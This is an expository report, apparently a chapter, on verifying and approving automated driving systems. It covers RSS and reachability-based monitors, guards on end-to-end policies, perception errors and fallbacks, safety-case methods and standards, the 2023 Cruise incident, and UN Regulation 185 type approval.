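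The front car's braking is just as uncertain, since the ADS can't know the condition or type of that car's brakes and tyres. If the front car brakes harder than B, the proof no longer applies. Setting B to infinity covers even a front car that hits a wall, but the safe gap then grows to 68 metres if the ADS brakes at 4 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between realistic assumptions and useful driving, and argue that regulators should set the values. *Vision Zero* (2019), which extends RSS to driver assistance, likewise limits its guarantee to situations where all road users comply with the model.

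These choices resemble the choice of a human comparator because somebody has to decide how much danger a reasonable driver should expect from others. The engineering association IEEE standardised part of this decision in 2022 with standard 2846, which defines a minimum set of assumptions about reasonably foreseeable behaviour. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024) describes ways to find and validate values for these assumptions, so two developers could follow the same guidance and arrive at different safe gaps. IEEE warns that complying with the recommended practice does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

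The parameters are still much easier to dispute than a network's weights. A regulator can measure how hard cars brake on public roads, publish a value for B and check that every manufacturer uses it.

Even with agreed parameters, RSS would determine only who caused a crash. In the earlier example of a cut-in, the ADS travels at 30 m/s and the other car moves in 25 metres ahead at 20 m/s. Assuming the ADS brakes at 4 m/s², the safe gap at those speeds is 114 metres, so under RSS the other driver has cut in recklessly. UN Regulation 157 still requires the ADS to avoid a crash in this case. The fifth RSS rule also calls for avoiding it where possible, but the proof about following distance doesn't guarantee that the ADS can.

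### Everywhere another road user could be

Reachability analysis calculates all the space that other road users could occupy, instead of using a separate formula for each manoeuvre. Matthias Althoff and colleagues developed it to check planned paths during driving. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) explains that the computer first works out where another car could physically go, then removes the regions that the car could enter only by breaking traffic rules. It accepts the planned path if, at every moment, the space that the ADS would occupy does not overlap with the remaining regions.

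The ADS also needs a way to stop. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), the planner always has a verified fail-safe path. It looks for a new path that will leave another fail-safe manoeuvre available at the next step. If it can't find one, it follows the old fail-safe path to a stop. Like the safety argument in RSS, this one is inductive and requires a safe starting point.

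The longer the car takes to stop, the more cautious it has to be. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, and a pedestrian 12 metres ahead is standing 3 metres to the side of its path and can move at up to 2 m/s. If the car brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 2.5 seconds and 12.5 metres to stop. The pedestrian could be in front of it by then, so the monitor rejects the path. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 1.25 seconds and 6.25 metres, before the pedestrian could reach its path, so the monitor accepts. Gentler braking is more comfortable, but it makes the car give way to more people who were never going to step out. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range* uses 4 m/s² as a compromise.

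Predicting less movement can reduce this caution. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) identifies what a pedestrian is currently doing and uses recordings of people doing the same thing to calculate the area the pedestrian could reach. This area is smaller, but the guarantee depends on classifying the behaviour correctly and on the recordings including the most extreme thing a person might do next.

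The guarantee has the same limit as RSS. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) notes that Althoff's method leaves out behaviour for which only the other driver would be to blame. *SanDRA* (2025), which uses reachable sets to check a language model's decisions, likewise claims to avoid collisions only for behaviour consistent with the traffic rules and models it assumes, which excludes a drunk driver on the wrong side of the road.

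Computing time is another obstacle. *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) notes that researchers had already demonstrated online checks of lane changes on a real Cadillac SRX, but more detailed vehicle models take longer to calculate. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to imitate a conventional reachability tool. The network cut the time per step from about 10 seconds to 0.1 seconds, so five steps take half a second instead of 51 seconds. A car at 8 m/s, the highest starting speed in the tests, travels 4 metres in that half-second.

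The gain in speed weakens the guarantee, because it comes from putting a learned component into the part of the system that was supposed to be provable. A safe calculation must cover the whole reachable area, but the network's answer covered on average 98.6% of it after one step and 95.1% after five. The missing 5% could include the place where the other car will be. The network and the conventional tool gave the same safety verdict in all 100 trials with one vehicle and all 100 with two, but each set of trials is too small to rule out disagreement in up to 3% of similar cases. Fan and colleagues acknowledge a small probability of error.

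Designers usually keep learned outputs out of monitors for this reason, but a monitor that can't use them may perform poorly. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) calls the limited performance of monitors a major bottleneck and derives conditions under which a monitor can use the learned component's outputs and still keep its formal guarantee. Unlike in Fan's approach, the guarantee does not depend on the learned outputs being right.

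### A guard on an end-to-end policy

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tests a guard on TransFuser v6, an end-to-end policy that drives in the CARLA simulator. "Neuro-symbolic" means that a neural network works together with explicit rules. The guard's five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. Each rule limits either the throttle and brake or the steering. If the policy's command breaks a limit, the guard substitutes the closest command that satisfies every limit.

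For a red light d metres away, the highest speed from which the car can stop is √(2bd), where b is its braking deceleration. With 20 metres left and braking of 5 m/s², that is 14.1 m/s, so a car travelling at 15 m/s has to slow down. The obstacle rule is a variant of the RSS formula that leaves out acceleration during the response. In the worked example, it gives a gap of 35 metres instead of 43. The shorter gap is defensible because the guard blocks the throttle unless the obstacle is clearly pulling away.

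The main test used Fail2Drive, a benchmark with 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same hazard on the same road, but one uses objects and layouts familiar from training and the other uses unfamiliar ones. The test included three runs of each route.

| | Policy alone | Policy with guard |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs, familiar routes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Successful runs, unfamiliar routes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
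| Runs with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Runs with a collision with the surroundings | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Runs with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Runs with an infraction for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The guard helped most where the policy was weakest. In one case the policy accelerated towards a wall painted to look like open road, and the guard braked because the radar detected something solid. But the guard also caused delays, which raised timeouts by 5 to 8 percentage points. On Bench2Drive, a benchmark of more familiar situations, the success rate fell from 99.0% to 94.8% with the guard.

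Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guarded policy themselves but took the unguarded policy's main scores from a public leaderboard, so differences in set-up may have contributed to the gap in scores. Pedestrian collisions were also few, falling from 19 to 9 if the collision figures refer to the 300 runs on unfamiliar routes. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a fall at least that large about 4% of the time, but three runs on the same route are not fully independent.

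Pedestrian collisions still occurred in 3% of the guarded runs, although one of the rules exists to prevent them. The guard gets its object list and scene map from the same network it is supposed to check, so the guard and the network can miss the same person. The guard also uses the policy's planned path to decide which obstacles matter, and becomes more permissive when the policy seems to be steering around something. An auditor can trace every intervention to a rule, but can't use the rules to find a danger that was missing from the guard's input.

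### When perception is wrong

A monitor's guarantee holds as long as perception is right, other road users stay within the assumed limits, and a safe fallback exists. The rate of crashes that the ADS causes is therefore at most the sum of the rates at which these conditions fail. Testers can measure these rates, but the sum overstates the crash rate because most failures are harmless. If cars in front braked harder than assumed once in 100,000 miles, the sum would allow ten crashes per million miles from this cause alone, five times the average human rate of police-reported crashes. To get a useful figure, testers would also have to estimate how often such a failure leads to a crash.

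Small perception errors can use up the safety margin. In the worked example where the ADS brakes at 4 m/s², suppose it measures the front car's speed as 22 m/s when it is really 20. The formula then gives a safe gap of 37.9 metres instead of 43.2. If the sensors miss the front car, the monitor cannot calculate a gap.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose redundancy, with at least two independent sensing systems able to detect any object. They aim for one death per billion hours and say that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate the sensing, because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. If each of two systems dangerously misses an object in one hour out of 30,000, and their errors are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 900 million hours. But if 1% of the misses have a shared cause, such as fog or a gap in the training data, both fail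 about once in 3 million hours, which is 300 times as often. An assessor therefore most needs to test the claim of independence, which is hard because joint failures are rare.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) tried to correct perception errors during driving. They simulated cruise control in 54 scenarios, which combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. The speed controller used the RSS formula to brake when a collision threatened. With the true positions from the simulator, the car was safe in all 54 scenarios. When it relied on two learned detectors, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear weather, and in the other 45 it hit the car ahead or left its lane.

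The correction by Miao and colleagues uses another network to estimate the range of situations that could have produced a given reading, and gives the controller the riskiest one. If the camera reports a gap of 40 metres but the real gap could be anywhere from 30 to 45, the controller acts as if it were 30. They prove that this keeps the car safe as long as the true situation is always within the estimated range. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe, and the car took only 2.8% longer on average than one with perfect perception.

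In the other 12 scenarios, the true situation fell outside the range. On test data, the range contained the true situation for 91.2% of readings. The proof is valid, but its main assumption is a statistical claim about a trained network. Collecting more data could raise this figure, though Miao and colleagues accept that no method based on data can guarantee 100%. The results also come from a simulator, in weather chosen because the detectors failed in it, and the scenarios involve only one other vehicle.

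### When stopping is the hazard

The usual fallback is to brake to a stop. Most proofs treat a stationary car as safe, but its safety depends on where it stops and who is behind. Suppose a monitor brakes at 8 m/s² because of a false alarm, with both cars at 20 m/s and a human driver following 20 metres behind. If that driver takes 1.15 seconds to react, as in the UN's fixed-delay model, and brakes at 6 m/s², they hit the ADS at 11.7 m/s (42 km/h). If the ADS had braked at 4 m/s², the driver would have stopped in time. Under RSS, the following driver would be responsible for keeping too short a gap, but the crash could still injure people and would count towards the ADS's crash rate.

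A car can also avoid a collision but stop where it shouldn't stay, such as on a level crossing, in a motorway lane just past a bend, or on a road that an ambulance needs. In one of the guard's failures, the policy planned a path into the oncoming lane, no command satisfied the rules, and the guard stopped the car, which the benchmark recorded as a timeout. On a real road, a car that had already crossed the centre line would have been in the way of oncoming traffic. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues explain that the guard can block an unsafe command but can't produce a safe path that the policy never proposed.

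Pulling over is often safer than stopping in the lane, but the car has to keep moving and detect what is around it. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her along the road. Staying still would have been safer there, but stopping on a level crossing could be fatal. A fallback that has to choose between stopping and pulling over needs some of the judgement that engineers had left to the learned policy, and may need it while the sensors are failing.

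*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most runtime filters focus on immediate dangers such as collisions or leaving the road. It proposes also checking whether the vehicle could still finish its trip after a command, reaching its remaining checkpoints and avoiding restricted areas. This check could prevent some strandings by rejecting a bad route before the car takes it, but it would not determine what the car should do when something unforeseen blocks every route.

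Adding more rules or wider margins can make such situations more common. Guan and colleagues warn that an overly conservative monitor can make a car freeze, that a permissive one adds little protection, and that a filter can hide weaknesses in the policy. They ask researchers to report what triggers the monitor, how often it intervenes, and how this affects progress, comfort and traffic violations. An approval authority could require the same figures for each software release. If interventions rose from one per 10,000 miles to one per 100 miles after retraining, the car would rely on its fallback a hundred times as often, even if the crash rate did not change at first.

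## Writing and judging the safety case

A developer that wants to release an ADS may have a few million miles of road data, a simulated crash rate, a proof about the monitor's braking rule and a record of how often the monitor intervened. These have no common unit, so they can't be added up. A safety case combines them in one argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) traces the practice to British rules from the 1980s that required chemical plants to explain in writing how they controlled their hazards. The UN rules on automated driving now rely on safety cases too.

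### Claims, evidence and defeaters

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) sets out the usual parts of a safety case. The developer starts with a claim that is too vague to test, such as "this ADS is acceptably safe on the streets of Leeds". The developer then breaks it into sub-claims until each is specific enough for evidence, such as a test report, to support or refute it directly. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claims. An assumption is a claim that the developer asserts without support. A side claim justifies a step in the reasoning, for example that the sub-claims together cover everything in the claim above them.

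A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. If the evidence is 10,000 simulated drives without a crash, one defeater is that the simulated pedestrians never run. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method makes defeaters an explicit part of the case. The developer has to answer each one or accept it openly as a remaining risk, as Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

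Safety arguments need defeaters because most are inductive, meaning the conclusion could be false even if all the evidence is correct. A proof can make one step certain, but the steps connecting that proof to real driving still depend on judgement.

### What the standards require

UL 4600, published in 2020, is the main standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles. Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026) write in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* that the case has to cover the vehicle, the infrastructure and the developer's processes, including its software tools and safety culture. Much of the standard consists of prompts that Wagner and Carlan paraphrase as "Have you considered this?" UL 4600 doesn't set a maximum crash rate, so two developers could both conform while accepting different levels of risk.

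UL 4600 also calls for a plan to monitor the case after release, using safety performance indicators. Wagner and Carlan distinguish these from evidence, which a developer gathers mostly before release to support a claim. An indicator is a measurement that would show the claim to be false. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the developer has to find out why, and may have to take the fleet off the road while it investigates.

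ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification, deals more with the engineering than with the form of the argument. It covers the design, verification and validation of an ADS, including risk criteria and measures for validation. Chen and colleagues draw four post-release stages from it: monitoring, handling incidents, managing changes, and updating and maintaining the vehicles. Mudunuri and colleagues recommend using the two documents together.

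Neither document explains in detail how to argue for a particular trained component. The University of York's AMLAS method does this in six stages, each with its own pattern of argument. For a pedestrian detector, engineers would:

1. describe the detector's role in the car and where the car will drive;
2. derive a requirement from the safety of the whole car, such as the distance at which the detector must find a person;
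3. justify the training and test data, for instance by showing that they include enough children and enough rain;
4. justify the choice of model and how they trained it;
5. test the detector on data that its developers have not used;
6. show that it still meets the requirement once it is in the car.

Schnitzer and colleagues call AMLAS generic because it does not assume any particular weaknesses of AI. They start from a list of known concerns, such as wrong labels in the training data, and argue that each is absent. This gives an auditor more to check, but nobody can show that the list is complete. Chen and colleagues add that AMLAS focuses on development and that engineers must do most of the work by hand. For an end-to-end policy, the second stage of AMLAS again produces only the requirement "drive safely". One way to avoid this is to argue about one behaviour at a time.

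### A fragment for pedestrian crossings

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a learned policy drives on city streets with a 30 mph limit, and a runtime monitor can brake. The developer claims that the ADS fails to yield at most once in ten million encounters with pedestrians at crossings without signals.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The policy fails to yield in at most 1 of 10,000 encounters | Road: 30,000 encounters with a safety driver on board, no failures | The new streets resemble the old ones |
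| This also holds for pedestrians who are hidden until late | Simulation: 30,000 such encounters, no failures | Simulated pedestrians move like real ones |
| The monitor's braking rule stops the car in time | Proof, for any pedestrian reported when the car is at least 22 m from the crossing | The brakes achieve 6 m/s² within half a second |
| When the policy fails to yield, the monitor fails to stop the car in at most 1 of 1,000 cases | Monitor: 3,000 track and simulator runs with the policy's yielding switched off, no failures | The monitor's inputs are correct |

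The simulation fills a gap in the road data. If one pedestrian in a hundred is hidden until late, the road log contains only about 300 such pedestrians, too few to show a failure rate below 1 in 100 for that group. The 22 metres is the distance the car covers from a speed of 13.4 m/s, with 6.7 metres in the first half second and another 15 while braking.

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in N takes 3N encounters or runs without a failure, the same rule used earlier for miles without a crash. If the policy and the monitor fail independently, their limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 can be multiplied to give a combined limit of 1 in ten million. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that both hold is at least 90%. A developer might be content with that, but an assessor should now look for flaws in the argument.

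The weakest step is the assumption that the policy and the monitor fail independently. Both use the same perception system, and the engineers left it working when they switched off the policy's yielding. Suppose that one in ten of the policy's failures begins with a pedestrian whom perception missed. The monitor cannot brake for these people, so the ADS fails about once in 100,000 encounters, a hundred times as often as claimed. In a fleet with 50,000 encounters a week, that is a failure every two weeks instead of one every four years. These failures may also be missing from the road log. If the car's own detections determine what counts as an encounter, the 30,000 encounters exclude any pedestrian it never detected. The developer could give the monitor a separate radar or lidar detector and measure how often that detector and the policy's perception system miss the same person, or claim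 a failure rate of only 1 in 100,000.

Another defeater is that the test record may leave out encounters in which safety drivers took control. Suppose the developer excluded 40 such crossings because the policy had not completed them. Drivers intervene where they expect trouble, so these are the encounters that matter most. If a simulation of what would have happened without the takeovers shows five failures, the upper limit on the policy's failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,900. That figure still depends on simulating how each pedestrian would have reacted.

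An assessor can also challenge the developer's definition of "yield". Suppose the developer counts a failure only when the pedestrian is already on the crossing. The British Highway Code also advises drivers to give way to people waiting at a zebra crossing. A car that drove past everyone waiting could still get a perfect score, and scoring more encounters the same way would not reveal the fault. The developer would have to rewrite the claim and go through the recordings again.

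After release, the developer can use the monitor's interventions as an indicator of the policy's failure rate. If the policy fails in at most 1 of 10,000 encounters, the fleet should average no more than five interventions for such failures a week. At that rate, the chance of twelve or more in one week would be less than 1%. This indicator excludes failures involving pedestrians whom the monitor misses, so people would also have to review a random sample of video from crossings.

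### Waymo's criteria for release

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo constructs its safety case. It divides hazards into those of the vehicle and its computers, those of its driving, and those of running the service, such as errors in remote assistance. For each of Waymo's test methods, the case claims that the pass criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the system meets it. Waymo therefore has to justify using NIEON, its model of an attentive driver, as a benchmark, as well as report the system's score against it.

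Waymo writes its safety case in tables, with columns for the context, argument, evidence, limitations and counter-arguments. The 2023 paper explains this method but does not contain the case.

In a 2025 update, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues list twelve criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether to release a new version. Several concern driving: avoiding collisions that others start, the predicted crash rate compared with a human benchmark, obeying traffic rules, and behaviour around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. One covers improper stops and strandings, including those near high-speed roads. Another covers situations with a high potential for injury, including how often engineers still discover new ones. The rest mostly concern processes, such as cybersecurity, hazard analysis, resolving known faults and monitoring the fleet.

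The owner of each test method reports on the new version to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to a safety board. The board also decides how to release the version. It can cap the fleet's mileage, introduce the software in stages, or allow fewer miles in a city where the weather is less familiar. These limits are useful when the evidence is uncertain, because fewer people are exposed if the prediction is wrong.

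Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, as a verifiable standard requires, but the paper does not include them. There is also no formula for combining the criteria. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet calculate a single total for such different risks, so the board forms an overall judgement, and no criterion automatically takes priority. They are probably right about the total, since a software vulnerability and a stranded car cannot be measured in the same unit. But two boards could read the same twelve reports and reach different decisions, and an outsider could not tell which had applied the standard correctly. A regulator could make the judgement easier to check by requiring Waymo to disclose every missed target and why the board accepted it.

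### Templates for newer designs

Chen and colleagues propose a method intended to make the safety case for end-to-end driving complete. They divide development into requirements, testing and the period after release, and subdivide these into fifteen stages. For each stage, they ask about the people, tools, methods, materials and organisation involved, and how the developer checked each of these. This produces at least 150 smaller cases, before anyone adds defeaters.

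Chen and colleagues, one of whom works at Wayve, apply parts of this method to the company's AV2.0 system. Their evidence about the people who plan the tests includes the test manager's CV, supported by a report that the manager is suitably qualified. This evidence is easy to audit, and it matters because unqualified testers could miss a dangerous fault, but a developer could complete all fifteen worksheets and still have a car that ignores people waiting to cross. The sample worksheet has columns for claims, evidence and checks on the evidence, but none for defeaters, the main innovation of Assurance 2.0.

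Near the top of the safety case, Chen and colleagues replace the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe with the claim that it meets all its requirements. They add a side claim that the requirements are complete and correct. This step can be reasonable for ordinary software, but for an end-to-end policy, the semantic gap makes the side claim the hardest part of the case to support.

Vision-language-action policies add another hazard, because a passenger may be able to give the car instructions. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) use SimLingo, a policy that drives in the CARLA simulator, to develop two reusable arguments, one that the system rejects dangerous instructions and one that it accepts safe ones. The same instruction can belong in either group, since "reverse" may be safe on an empty street but deadly with a child behind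 the car.

Yu and colleagues extend the hazard analysis that carmakers already use to find the dangerous combinations. They consider nine situations, including changing lanes, overtaking and reversing, and ask what a dangerous instruction could cause in each. They also record what should happen after a safe instruction, which ordinary hazard analysis leaves out. Including both kinds of instruction prevents a developer from passing the test with a car that refuses every instruction.

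The resulting case applies to a simulator. For example, Yu and colleagues argue that SimLingo should accept safe instructions partly to avoid collecting too many penalty points, which matter in CARLA but not on a street. A developer of a real car would have to replace that reason and provide evidence that the policy can tell safe instructions from dangerous ones on real roads. The patterns show where this evidence belongs in the argument.

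### How an assessor grades a case

An assessor has to judge whether the evidence supports the claims, not just check that documents are present. *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2026) proposes two scores for each claim. Procedural support measures whether the developer has specified a proper process, and implementation support measures whether the developer has applied it. A separate score covers the status of each piece of evidence.

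For the road data in the example, the first score would depend on whether the developer had written rules for recognising an encounter and judging a failure. The second would depend on records showing that reviewers followed those rules for all 30,000 encounters. The evidence might score poorly on status if the log was unfinished or came from an older release. With separate scores, the developer can see what to repair, since better record-keeping would not fix a bad definition of "yield".

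High scores would not prove the claim, because the reviewers could have followed a careful written procedure that excluded the safety drivers' interventions. Schnelle and colleagues, whose method comes from Waymo, accept that the scores alone are not conclusive and intend them mainly for internal decisions about improvements.

*Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) presents a three-stage method for assessing safety cases during development. The method includes comparing the developer's argument with cases that reviewers have already examined, such as the open template Wagner helped write, and evaluating the quality of the evidence. Wagner has applied the method to cases from several developers.

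An early start lets a developer change the car when the assessor finds a gap. Comparing the case with a template also saves time and exposes missing topics, but it is less likely to expose a hazard that the template's writers overlooked. An assessor who has helped to improve a case for two years may also find it hard to reject. A regulator could keep the benefits by having one assessor advise during development and another, who has not seen the earlier drafts, write defeaters before release.

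### Bias, doubt and secrecy

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which considers safety cases for advanced AI in general, reports the related criticism that they can create a false sense of assurance when it is in fact very hard to write an adequate one or review it effectively.

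Waymo addresses the objection partly through its columns for limitations and counter-arguments. Safety experts also write the case separately from the people who run the tests, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. These measures should help, but everyone involved works for the company. The counter-argument column records only alternatives to Waymo's approach and the company's reasons for rejecting them. A defeater such as "our cars may not detect people in wheelchairs" is not an alternative approach, and the company may have no good reason to reject it. Assurance 2.0 deals with the objection more directly by making the search for defeaters part of the work. That search works best if the people doing it gain nothing from a release.

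Another objection is that nobody can say how much confidence a whole case deserves. If a case needed 150 sub-claims to be true, and the assessor was 99% sure of each, the chance that all were true would be only 22% if they were independent. To be 95% sure that all were true, the assessor would need to be about 99.97% sure of each. Real cases are less fragile than this, because some evidence overlaps and some false sub-claims would do little harm. But a long list of well-supported claims can still leave considerable doubt.

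*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) proposes calculating confidence with belief theory, which separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. An assessor who knows nothing about a sensor can record complete uncertainty instead of giving it a 50% chance of working. A network of probabilities then carries these judgements up to the top claim. This shows how each judgement affects the result, but the inputs are still opinions, so a figure such as 93.7% would look more exact than it is. It seems better to calculate confidence where there are events to count, as with the crossing encounters, and to state the remaining doubts in words.

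Developers also sometimes write the argument after they have finished the design. Chen and colleagues note that engineers may use the standard diagrams to document decisions they have already made. The procedure that Yu and colleagues describe carries this risk, because engineers build the argument first and then search the system's existing documents for evidence to attach to each goal. Yu and colleagues reply that engineers can see what remains to be done when a goal has no evidence. That is true if the engineers can still delay the release. Waymo, too, had a safety framework for years before writing a formal case around it, and describes the case as a way to test that framework.

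Wagner and Carlan's remedy is a "live" safety case, linked to current test results, so that a change to the system automatically flags the claims it affects. A regulator could also require developers to file their claims, thresholds and definitions before testing. If a developer later changed "a pedestrian on or waiting at the crossing" to "a pedestrian on the crossing", the assessor would see the change and could ask why.

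Commercial secrecy makes these faults harder for outsiders to find. A full case may reveal how the software works, where it is weak and how an attacker might exploit it, so developers have good reasons not to publish everything. An independent assessor can read the confidential parts. In November 2025 Waymo (2025) announced that the inspection company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. According to EVMagz, the audit found that the programme complied with an industry guide to assessing safety cases and with ISO 15026-2, an international standard on their structure. The audit is independent evidence about Waymo's methods and processes, but it does not let a third party recalculate whether a particular release met its targets.

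Developers could publish much more without giving away their software. Wagner and Carlan have released the top nine levels of their template because they think safety should be a condition of deployment rather than a competitive advantage. For the crossing example, a company could publish the claim, the definition of "yield", the number of encounters and failures, and the defeaters it had accepted, while keeping the weights and raw recordings private. Publishing the accepted defeaters would be uncomfortable because a lawyer could quote them after a crash, but critics need to see them more than any other part.

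### Cruise and the company behind the software

A robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over while she was underneath it.

A safety case could have covered this software failure. The rule "pull over after a minor collision" depends on the software correctly identifying what the car has hit and where that person or object is now. The obvious defeater is that somebody may be under the car. To answer it, Cruise would have needed a reliable way to detect a trapped person, or a rule that the car stay where it was until a human had checked. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responded after a collision.

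Cruise's own conduct did at least as much damage. Its staff met officials the next day and did not mention that the car had dragged the woman. They had planned to show a full video, but connection problems disrupted some of the showings. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not conclude that staff had set out to deceive them. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business the following month.

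The crossing example would not have revealed such a problem, because its evidence comes from the developer's own logs and its argument depends on the developer reporting them fully. One of the three main branches in Wagner and Carlan's template is an argument that the organisations that build and operate the car have sound safety management and a sound safety culture. They make it a main branch because readers need that assurance before they can trust the rest of the argument. Waymo's criteria also include monitoring the fleet and suspending the service if necessary, and Waymo separately reviews whether it is ready to manage incidents.

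Such claims need better evidence than a policy document or a staff survey. For a company like Cruise, the case would need at least these claims:

- after a serious crash, a named person can stop the fleet without approval from the commercial managers;
- regulators receive the complete recording and a written account of everything the car did, including after the impact;
- engineers check that account against the vehicle's logs before the company sends it;
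- staff who notice an omission can report it outside their own chain of command.

An assessor can test most of this with an unannounced drill, by simulating a crash that contains an embarrassing detail and checking whether the company includes the detail in the mock report. The number of past reports the company later had to correct would also be useful. But a company that leaves facts out of a crash report may also leave them out of its safety case. The strongest evidence about its honesty therefore has to come from records it doesn't control, such as police reports, confidential interviews with staff, and crash recordings that the car sends to the regulator automatically.

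## Approving a system and watching it in service

A developer can withhold its safety case from the public, but not from an authority whose permission it needs. The European Union, Japan and many other countries use type approval, in which an authority examines a vehicle design before the manufacturer may sell cars built to it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA tests some of them and investigates defects once they are on sale. According to *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026), the risk of bad evidence under type approval is concentrated in the test records and files that the authority reads before sale, while under self-certification it shifts to the reports that the regulator searches afterwards. If an authority accepts a flawed file, thousands of cars with the same flaw may go on sale, while a regulator that waits for reports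 usually can't act until somebody has crashed or complained.

### One set of rules under two treaties

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two rules on automated driving on 24 June 2026, which share a technical foundation but belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's approvals, and it binds the countries that apply it. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, calls such global regulations "non-binding templates" because each country decides whether and how to write them into its own law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member is still expected to begin its national process, and a country that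 cannot incorporate the rule has to explain why in writing.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said the rules were expected to enter into force about a month after the vote, but the formal notice for Regulation 185 gives a later date. The United Nations (2026) issued the notice on 30 July 2026, and governments have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object, the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027. It will not bind a government that objects or gives notice that it won't apply the regulation from that date.

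According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. It applies to systems that never need a driver and to those that drive themselves in some settings, such as motorways, but may ask a person to take over.

### What the manufacturer has to show

The approval process has five main parts:

1. An auditor examines the manufacturer's safety management system, which consists of its procedures for finding hazards, releasing software and learning from incidents.
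2. The manufacturer shows that its test environments, including its simulators, are credible.
3. It submits a safety case that the ADS is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver and poses no unreasonable risk.
4. The assessor runs confirmatory tests.
5. The manufacturer shows that it can monitor the cars after deployment, store safety data on board and report serious events.

The pedestrian-crossing example in the previous section shows how these parts depend on each other. During the audit, the authority could find out who decided what counted as an encounter, and whether the same person could approve a release. It would then examine the simulator, because the claim about pedestrians who are hidden until late relies on 30,000 simulated encounters. If the simulated pedestrians never run, the authority can reject that part of the safety case, however well it is written. Inside Global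 Tech adds that regulators will audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions.

### What a confirmatory test confirms

A confirmatory test could examine the car anew or check the manufacturer's honesty. Proposals for the official guidance differ in how much weight they give each purpose.

The European Commission's *ADS: Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1* (2026) would let the assessor choose test scenarios based on the system's description, its safety concept and the claims in the safety case. The tests could be virtual and could take place inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it. The assessor could therefore test how a car designed for dry roads responds when it starts to rain.

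The engineering society SAE put more emphasis on checking the manufacturer's results. One of its proposals, *ADS: Confirmatory testing/approval of manufacturer's scenarios* (2026), would state that confirmatory testing verifies the accuracy of the manufacturer's tests. The assessor would deal with missing scenarios before that testing. Under SAE's *ADS: Approval of the manufacturer's test scenarios* (2026), an assessor who notices a gap could tell the manufacturer and ask for more evidence, or ask for variations in speeds, distances and other conditions. The manufacturer would then supply the new evidence.

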